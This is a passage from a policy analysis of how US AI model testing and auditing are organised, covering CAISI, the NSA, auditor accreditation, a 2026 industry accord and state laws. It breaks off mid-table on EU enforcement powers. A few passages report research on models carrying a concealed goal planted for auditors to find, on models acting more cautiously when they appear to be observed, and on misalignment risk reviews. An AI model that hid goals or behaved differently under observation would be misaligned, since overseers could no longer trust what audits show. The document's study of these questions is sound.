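CAISSI sells nothing and carries out no cyber operations, so it seems better placed to test impartially. It was already competing for that job in May, when spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to prefer the intelligence agencies.

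On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The story, which Gizmodo summarises in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why the centre had also removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

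The halt was not total. In July NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. In October Scale published the DualChem results from its partnership with the centre, as FedScoop reported. But the first publication concerned a Chinese model, the second came from a private company, and neither included what government testers had found in an American model before its release.

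Officials could easily defend a short pause in publishing while they decided which findings to classify. That explanation was weaker by November. The agencies had completed the framework three months earlier, but the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. A desire to shield American companies doesn't fully explain the pause either. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study.

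Whatever its motive, a tester that doesn't publish its findings leaves the developer to announce them. The public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards, so readers would have no way to know if the researchers had also listed weaknesses.

The centre's leaders changed quickly too. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as director in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Washington Post's account that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* says the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being brought in. Fall resigned in July after three months. The department confirmed his resignation but gave no reason in the part of its response reported in Axios' *Trump AI security agency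 head resigns* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since.

A director who used to work for a developer has a possible conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to bar them from decisions about their old employer and have them sell any shares in it. If the White House dismissed Burns because of Anthropic in particular, during a quarrel with the company, that looks more like political pressure. A published rule that applied to former staff of every developer would make it easier to tell whether a dismissal was due to a conflict of interest or political pressure.

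In October Reuters, citing The Information, said that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. According to a Commerce Department official, Lutnick had invited the two to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the department. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. An informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress to know whom to question about a missing report.

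Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a tester that senior officials ignore has little effect however independent it is, and CAISSI badly needs staff. But these benefits are only predicted, whereas the silence and the turnover have already happened. Another difficulty is that testers would report to the people who negotiate with developers over launches, since the offices of Kratsios and Cairncross asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

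CAISSI thus shows most of the signs of political pressure. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed one of its findings.

The NSA also depends on developers for access to models. Outside evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The NSA can offer companies more in return and has more ways to press them for access, but the order gives it no legal right to an unreleased model either.

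### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres do the testing instead of the NSA, which would keep the decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for one government sponsor. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

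The agencies would write the classified benchmark as they do now. A developer that volunteered would give its model to one of the centres, which would test it in a sealed environment and keep complete records. The centre would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined, and would explain its methods and their limits. The NSA director would use that report to decide. Liu bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

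Allowing a verdict of "undetermined" is a good idea, because testers who have to choose between yes and no will sometimes present a weak result as a firm one. The written record matters even more, because an NSA director who overruled the centre would know that a document showed it.

In the full memo, included in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Liu estimates that the plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, so each would cost $1 million to $5 million in the first year. Liu calls the figures a starting point and leaves a firm estimate to the Defense Department. Even the low estimate for the first year is three times CAISSI's annual allocation, which is one reason Liu doesn't give the job to CAISSI.

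The centres would be independent of developers, who neither fund nor choose them, but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, sponsors all four. The US government's statistics on research centres, compiled by NCSES, list the NSA itself as the sponsor of one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing. If that centre reported that an NSA benchmark was badly designed, it would be criticising the agency that funds the centre.

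Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are better choices. Their sponsor is the department's research and engineering office, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*. A centre can disagree with its sponsor, and technical staff with a long contract and a professional reputation often do. But the defence secretary oversees both the sponsor and the NSA, so the arrangement offers little protection if the pressure comes from the secretary or above. Liu concedes that the centres "are not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would improve on the current order.

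That modest claim seems right. The proposal would reduce self-review by having another body check the test, but the NSA would still help write the benchmark, make the final decision and use the models. Three additions would strengthen the proposal at little cost. The government could exclude any centre that the NSA sponsors or that helped write the benchmark. It could also fix the centres' funding several years in advance. Finally, each report could go at the same time to a cleared reader outside the Defense Department, so that nobody could quietly send it back for revision.

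Sponsorship by another department would also have drawbacks. An earlier memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, suggests a similar centre under the Commerce Department. The centre would be outside the military chain of command, but its duties would include supporting export promotion, so its staff might have to help sell a model abroad after finding fault with it.

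Liu also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after taking public comments. An organisation would have to show a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, adequate security, a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage, and willingness to log its use of the model. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify an applicant, but could not be the reason for choosing it. Liu puts the cost at $2.5 million plus less than $1 million a year. The public benefit criterion will be hard to apply, since nobody can easily weigh a bank's profits against the safety of its customers, but even rough public criteria would help a small water company judge whether to apply.

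### Two precedents

The United States has split up an agency with conflicting duties before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and keeping it safe. In hearings on reactors' emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, experts from the commission's own laboratories testified to doubts about the safety criteria the commission was defending. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and the development of nuclear power.

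Congress separated promotion from safety, but the new regulator still wrote the standards, inspected the plants and decided on the licences, so this case doesn't show that those jobs need separate bodies. Others could check the regulator's work through public hearings, the courts and a standing committee of reactor experts that published its advice. Habits changed slowly after the split, partly because many of the regulator's staff came from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

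CAISI has the older kind of mandate, which combines evaluation with promotion. Lutnick said in 2025 that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The two jobs are now also combined at a higher level. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating efforts to keep America ahead in AI.

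The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the opposite mistake, in which a regulator keeps the authority to decide but delegates too much of the testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do certification work for it, because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft. By the time of the MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. Congressional investigators later found that 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey had said they felt undue pressure.

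The MAX had new flight control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail's control surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over which company employees do delegated work and barred companies from interfering with them.

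The FAA had the final say throughout, but that didn't help. This is a warning for Liu's plan, even though the research centres are not the developer's employees. If the NSA director signs whatever the centre sends, the centre's judgment replaces the director's. The deciding agency needs a few people who can reread the records, question the result and notice when a developer has changed the model since the test, as Boeing changed MCAS.

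### The case for combining the roles

Few people can test a frontier model's hacking ability well, and the government competes with developers to hire them. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff for the job. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to "the most capable hacking tools" (Defense One, 2026). If the country has 40 suitable experts, dividing them among three bodies may produce three weak teams. This scarcity argument is strongest for cyber testing, because in chemistry and biology the government can also draw on health agencies and national laboratories.

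Separation also takes time. Under Liu's plan, the developer must hand the model to a centre, the centre must report to its sponsor, and the report must reach the NSA. If each step took two working days, the three would use six of the roughly 21 working days in a 30-day window. Standing contracts and accounts set up beforehand could save most of that time.

People who wrote a test also know its weaknesses, such as which tasks have an accidental shortcut and which scores depend on the computing budget. An official who sees only "62%" may treat it as exact. This is a good reason for the test's writers to help interpret results, but they don't have to make the decision as well.

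Combining roles inside government can make testing more independent of industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

Car safety shows that having one body test products and set the standard can work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars, analyses the data and sets the national standards. But it publishes its data, and anyone with enough money can buy the same car and crash it themselves, as American insurers regularly do through their own institute. A government that can't give outsiders the same chance to check its tests of an unreleased model has a stronger reason to separate the roles. The easiest compromise is to have the same people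 write and run the test, since expertise is scarcest there, and have different people set the threshold and make the final decision.

### A checklist of safeguards

Someone judging an arrangement can ask for the following, roughly in order of importance.

- Separate decision-makers. The official who decides on a model should not command the people who wrote the test or the people who want to use the model. Where one agency has to do everything, its testers and its operational users should at least have different bosses, and an outside body should hold a dated copy of the threshold.

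- Published reasons. The agency should publish a short unclassified explanation by a fixed date, or a signed statement that it is withholding one. Then a halt like the one in June becomes visible at once. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed benchmarks classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability that tells developers whether to expect a review.

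- Appeal. A developer should be able to ask cleared experts from outside the agency to re-examine a decision within, say, ten working days. Nobody will appeal against a mistake in the developer's favour, so the same experts should also review a random sample of models that the agency decided not to cover. If it made 24 such decisions in a year and four were wrong, a review of six would include at least one of the wrong ones about 71% of the time.

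- Outside replication. A second team should repeat part of the test on the same version of the model, with its own software. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* proposes a network of university and non-profit institutes with stable funding and computing power, and notes that groups without a relationship with a developer are often denied full access. Until such institutes exist, an allied government's testers or a research centre with another sponsor could do the work.

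- Rules on staff moving to and from developers. Testers should declare and sell shares in companies they test, and stay out of tests of a former employer for a year or two. Those who leave should wait before joining a company whose model they recently judged. American law already restricts former officials from lobbying their old agencies, but generally doesn't stop them from taking the job. Paul Nakasone, for example, left the NSA in 2024 and joined OpenAI's board the same year, according to The Washington Times (2024). A long ban would put off the very experts that testing bodies need, so six months with pay may work better than two years without it.

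## Accrediting and paying independent auditors

Teams that repeat a government's tests and experts who hear developers' appeals are useful only if people have reason to trust them. Trust is harder to establish for private auditors because the company they examine is usually also their customer. It helps if someone competent checks the auditors' work, which other industries do through accreditation. It also helps if auditors don't lose money by reporting bad news. Whether they do depends on who picks and pays them, which researchers have tested in an experiment with factories in India.

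### How accreditation works

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, checks samples against a published limit. An accreditor visits the laboratory to make sure that its staff and methods can produce reliable figures. The government recognises the accreditor, perhaps by accepting reports only from laboratories that hold its accreditation. People who have never heard of the laboratory can then rely on its figures.

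The main rules for this chain come from two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a testing laboratory must be impartial, keep clients' information confidential and show that its staff are competent. It must confirm that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records that would let someone else repeat the test. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, often through a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and checks which ones get the right answer.

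ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine a product, installation or process and often have to use professional judgement. The 2012 edition classifies them by independence. A type A body is not involved in designing, making, selling or using the things it inspects. A type B body inspects only for the organisation it belongs to, as a developer's own safety team does. A type C body also belongs to an organisation with a stake in the kind of things it inspects, but it may inspect for outsiders if it keeps inspection separate from the organisation's other work.

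Accreditors follow ISO/IEC 17011, which bars them from selling the services they accredit or advice on those services. The people who assess an applicant may not decide whether to accredit it. Accreditors must revisit accredited bodies at least every two years, reassess them within five, and be able to suspend or withdraw accreditation. Each accreditation has a published scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead has to apply again before it claims to be accredited to test for bacteria.

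An audit of a frontier developer would involve both laboratory work, such as running a hacking test, and work closer to inspection, such as judging whether the company follows its own safety policy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

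### The missing links for frontier AI

The biggest gap is that, as Krywko reports, no agreed standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It helps organisations think about risk but doesn't give them a test to pass. Accredited firms already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. But a company with sound procedures can earn that certificate even if its models are very good at hacking.

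Some newer schemes include technical tests. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a joint package that combines an examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. Desai calls this promising but warns that better methods don't make a result credible unless the people applying them are competent and independent.

Competence is hard to check because auditors have no routine proficiency test, but one experiment suggests how such a test could work. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but did not have its weights or training data, failed. An accreditor could test applicants the same way, using a new hidden flaw each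 time. The experiment had only four teams and one flaw, so it doesn't show how well auditors would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

Auditors also need to avoid influencing what they measure. In August 2026 the AI laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user seemed to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor whose account name reveals the audit may therefore see a somewhat better-behaved model than a customer does. Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that auditors have to sample the model without it detecting that they are watching. Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

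Accreditors are easier to find. The US government already has one in NIST, which houses CAISI and has long accredited laboratories that test voting machines and cryptographic products, among others. Before NIST could assess anyone's ability to test frontier models, it would need an agreed method and assessors who understand the work, and such assessors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand.

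### The September accord and its deadlines

The American government has instead started with a promise to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already did some of what they promised, or had committed to it before. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign.

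The accord's formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to work with an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' reports.

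Accounts of the auditor's job differ. Rugaber and colleagues write that the auditor will assess whether the company's controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, says auditors will assess whether the AI systems work as their designers intended. By December the White House described the task as "to monitor model safety". An auditor of controls might only check, for example, that a company has an alarm and that staff respond to it. Testing the systems requires access to the models, and monitoring is ongoing. A company that wanted to save money could choose the narrowest of these definitions.

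The deadlines were announced on 3 December, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day.

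The companies have four weeks, including Christmas, to find auditors, and they must hire them a month before the standards for the controls are due. The auditors could use that month to comment on drafts, but a firm that helps write the controls will later judge its own work. As Stan points out, there is also no deadline for finishing an audit. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will meet the auditor deadline even if it receives its first report in 2028.

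| Question | Position under the accord |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company, since it does the hiring |
| Who approves the choice? | No outside body has that job |
| What may the auditor see? | None of the dated commitments deals with access |
| Who reads the findings? | A committee of the company's board; publication is not among the dated commitments |
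| What follows a missed date? | The White House has announced no penalty |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, but named none of them at the time. His list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A company that misses a date would therefore mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. After the June export controls, that displeasure is a real but unpredictable threat, and it depends as much on how officials feel about the company as on what the company did.

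Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai adds that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Another commercial auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who do poor work for less. Desai and this auditor make a sound argument, although both work in the business they want regulated, Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, and they would gain from rules that shut out cheaper rivals.

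A company can shop for a favorable audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five competent firms independently assess the same borderline company, and each has a 60% chance of concluding that its controls are inadequate. An auditor picked at random would pass the company 40% of the time. If the company can learn from early conversations which way each firm leans, it will find at least one willing to pass it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

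The best argument for the accord is its speed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves other questions unanswered. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Legislators could learn from audits that begin in 2027 what such audits cost and which questions they can settle, but they will learn much less if the reports go only to the companies' boards.

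### What three states have done

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of these measures, so its account is favorable.

Illinois has the only mandate among the three. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year and sets rules on auditor access, record-keeping and publishing results. Developers must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and update it annually. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but if the developer wrote vague rules, violations will be hard to identify.

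California's SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The coalition describes the two bills as a licensing process. But a registry is weaker than accreditation unless someone tests applicants before listing them. The state could do this by requiring applicants to meet the working groups' standards.

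Virginia has so far ordered a study. Under HB 797, a joint commission of the legislature will recommend a law to license verification organisations through a new or existing state agency. The coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

No state has a complete system for auditing developers yet. Illinois requires an audit, California is preparing to decide who may perform one, and Virginia may license auditors later. If the states accepted each other's approvals of auditors, a developer that operates in all three could satisfy them with a single audit. Otherwise it might need three audits from the same few experts. The states could avoid this by agreeing on one list of auditors while each keeps its own rules about what developers must do.

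These laws build on SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind it. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

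SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. The Carnegie group concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Few people do this work, as the group members' careers illustrate. Since contributing to the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

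### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which is also how the September accord appears to work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

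The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a factory could not pick a lenient auditor or withhold payment. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more for accurate reports. The other 240 factories continued to hire their own auditors.

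Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. Since their skills were the same in both cases, this is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports.

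Factories in the reformed group also polluted less in response, with average pollution falling by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, where a regulator would want it.

### What may not carry over to AI

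The finding about honest reporting probably transfers better than the finding about pollution. Factories cut their pollution because the regulator that received the reports could fine them or close them. Under the accord, an auditor's report goes to the developer's board. Nobody can force the directors to delay a release, though a truthful report might persuade them to.

Gujarat's auditors also took physical measurements, which a second technician could repeat at the same chimney and compare with a legal limit. Two competent, honest AI auditors can disagree about whether a company's monitoring is adequate, so disagreement is weaker evidence of cheating. Spot-checks would work best on the parts of an audit that someone can repeat, such as a set of hacking tasks or a sample of safety logs.

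The accord has six signatories, and perhaps a handful of organisations could audit them. In a market this small, spot-checks are useful only if auditors report many separate findings. Suppose a careless auditor wrongly clears 30% of the items it examines. Reviewers who recheck ten randomly chosen items have a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the audit gives only an overall verdict, they have one item to recheck and a 30% chance of finding a mistake.

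With so few auditors, random assignment will also repeatedly give developers auditors who worked for a competitor the year before. Developers will worry about trade secrets, and some of the auditors will have real conflicts of interest. A workable rule might let a developer strike one name from the list before the draw, with published reasons. If four auditors qualify, striking one gives the developer's favourite a one-in-three chance of selection, whereas striking three would let the developer choose its auditor.

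In one respect, random assignment is more useful in a small market, because an auditor with two clients loses half its income if one drops it for being too strict. A central pool removes that threat.

The reformed group got random assignment, central payment and spot-checks together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the improvement. A government that adopted only the central pool might get a much smaller improvement. The improvement could also be smaller if AI auditors are more honest to begin with. The old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt, and nobody has shown anything similar among organisations that evaluate frontier models.

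A pool would cost the industry little. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. At an assumed $2 million each, six audits a year would cost $12 million, and repeating a fifth of the work would bring the total to $14.4 million. This is more than CAISI's whole allocation, but the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment. The companies could set up a pool now, without a new law, if they were willing to let someone else choose their auditors.

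### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review that METR published on 20 October 2026 gives an idea of what a good outside report looks like. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. For the review, METR had access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report.

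METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one.

A yes-or-no certificate would have recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic. METR's reasons matter more, because if a model is safe only because it lacks ability, a more capable version may not be safe. To convey more than a yes or no, financial auditors can approve the accounts, approve them with stated exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. A similar scale would suit AI audits, and METR's conclusion would probably count as approval with large exceptions.

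The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, is suspicious of such decisions and told Krywko that redactions are "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR's approach offers a partial solution. A reviewer who has read the withheld passages can tell everyone else whether the full evidence is better or worse than the published version suggests, without revealing what the passages say.

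This arrangement depended on goodwill on both sides. Anthropic chose to give METR access and could refuse next time. METR has said that it doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and usage credits. It therefore had no fee at stake, but it risked losing access by publishing an unflattering judgement and did so anyway, which speaks well of it. A system of yearly audits for six companies can't rely on finding a charity to do each one.

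Closer contact would not necessarily help either. Amodei's plan to embed outside evaluators in his company would give them better access to staff than a visiting reviewer gets. But Chiodo fears that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends, and Edwards calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would reduce this danger. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to step aside after five years, and AI auditors who work inside a company should probably leave sooner.

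### Who should accredit the auditors

The accreditor could be a government agency, a body run by industry, or a separate board under government supervision. The usual model for such a board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

| | Government agency | Industry body | Board like the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Officials | Developers and audit firms | The board, with a government agency's approval |
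| Who pays | Taxpayers, or auditors through fees | Members and applicants | Developers, through a compulsory levy |
| Main advantage | Legal authority and access to secret information | Can start quickly and knows the technology | Can inspect and punish auditors, on money that developers can't withhold |
| Main risk | Political pressure and a shortage of staff | Everyone who pays may prefer weak standards | Needs a law, and is expensive for six clients |

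A government accreditor could give auditors security clearances and let them work with classified tests, but it would also have the weaknesses of the agency that housed it. CAISI lost two directors within months and stopped most of its public reporting. An accreditor in that position could lose its independence even if no auditor had done anything wrong. NIST's existing accreditation programme is a better starting point than CAISI because it has its own established procedures and doesn't negotiate with developers over launches.

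Industry bodies can move faster. The AICPA and AIUC created their offering without waiting for a legislature, and audit firms know from experience which rules people can follow. Desai wants the companies that signed the accord to help set expectations, including minimum qualifications for assessors and disclosure of conflicts of interest. She also warns against standards so expensive that small developers can't take part. But developers would then be helping to write the rules for the people who judge them. An industry scheme would be more credible if users of the results, such as insurers, hospitals and banks, held a majority of the votes.

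Congress created the PCAOB after audits paid for by clients had failed. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen in 2002. Andersen's collapse shows that auditors stake their reputation whenever they sign, as the Transparency Coalition argues. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, and Andersen collapsed only after investors had lost their money.

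Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. The act also created the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, and can fine or ban firms. It inspects the work of the largest firms every year and of smaller ones at least every three years. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies.

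In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. But these were established firms working to detailed standards in a field with more than a century of practice. First-year AI audits are unlikely to be better, and nobody could tell how good they were without inspecting them.

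Inspectors need to keep their plans as secret as testers keep their questions. In 2017 the accounting firm KPMG dismissed several people after learning that former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had helped them obtain confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect. The lists let the firm review those files before the inspectors arrived.

Listed companies, not the PCAOB, still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors makes the decision instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor examines. The companies in the September accord have also promised independent board committees, and could let them hire and dismiss the AI auditor. This would be weaker than Gujarat's random assignment of auditors, since directors also want the company to do well, but it would cost nothing and could happen before 31 December.

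A board for AI could be small. Twenty staff at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or about $830,000 for each of the six companies. The board could start by registering auditors, setting a proficiency test and rechecking a sample of their work. It could write full audit standards, a harder task, after the first reports came in. If it also ran the payment pool, it would combine the PCAOB's inspections with the incentives that worked in Gujarat.

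The board's hardest decision would be whether to ban an audit firm. After Andersen collapsed, four large accounting firms were left to audit most big companies, and many people doubted that regulators would risk shutting down another. A market with three or four AI audit firms would have the same problem from the start. The board could instead ban individual auditors, or suspend a firm from new work while it finished existing audits under supervision. A firm that nobody can replace has little reason to fear losing its accreditation, so the board would also need an arrangement with a government tester or a foreign institute that could take over at short notice.

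## Legal powers to test models in the European Union and Australia

American and British testers need a developer's agreement to get a model before release, but the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

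The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. The duties apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

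### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out four powers, in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Power | Condition | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
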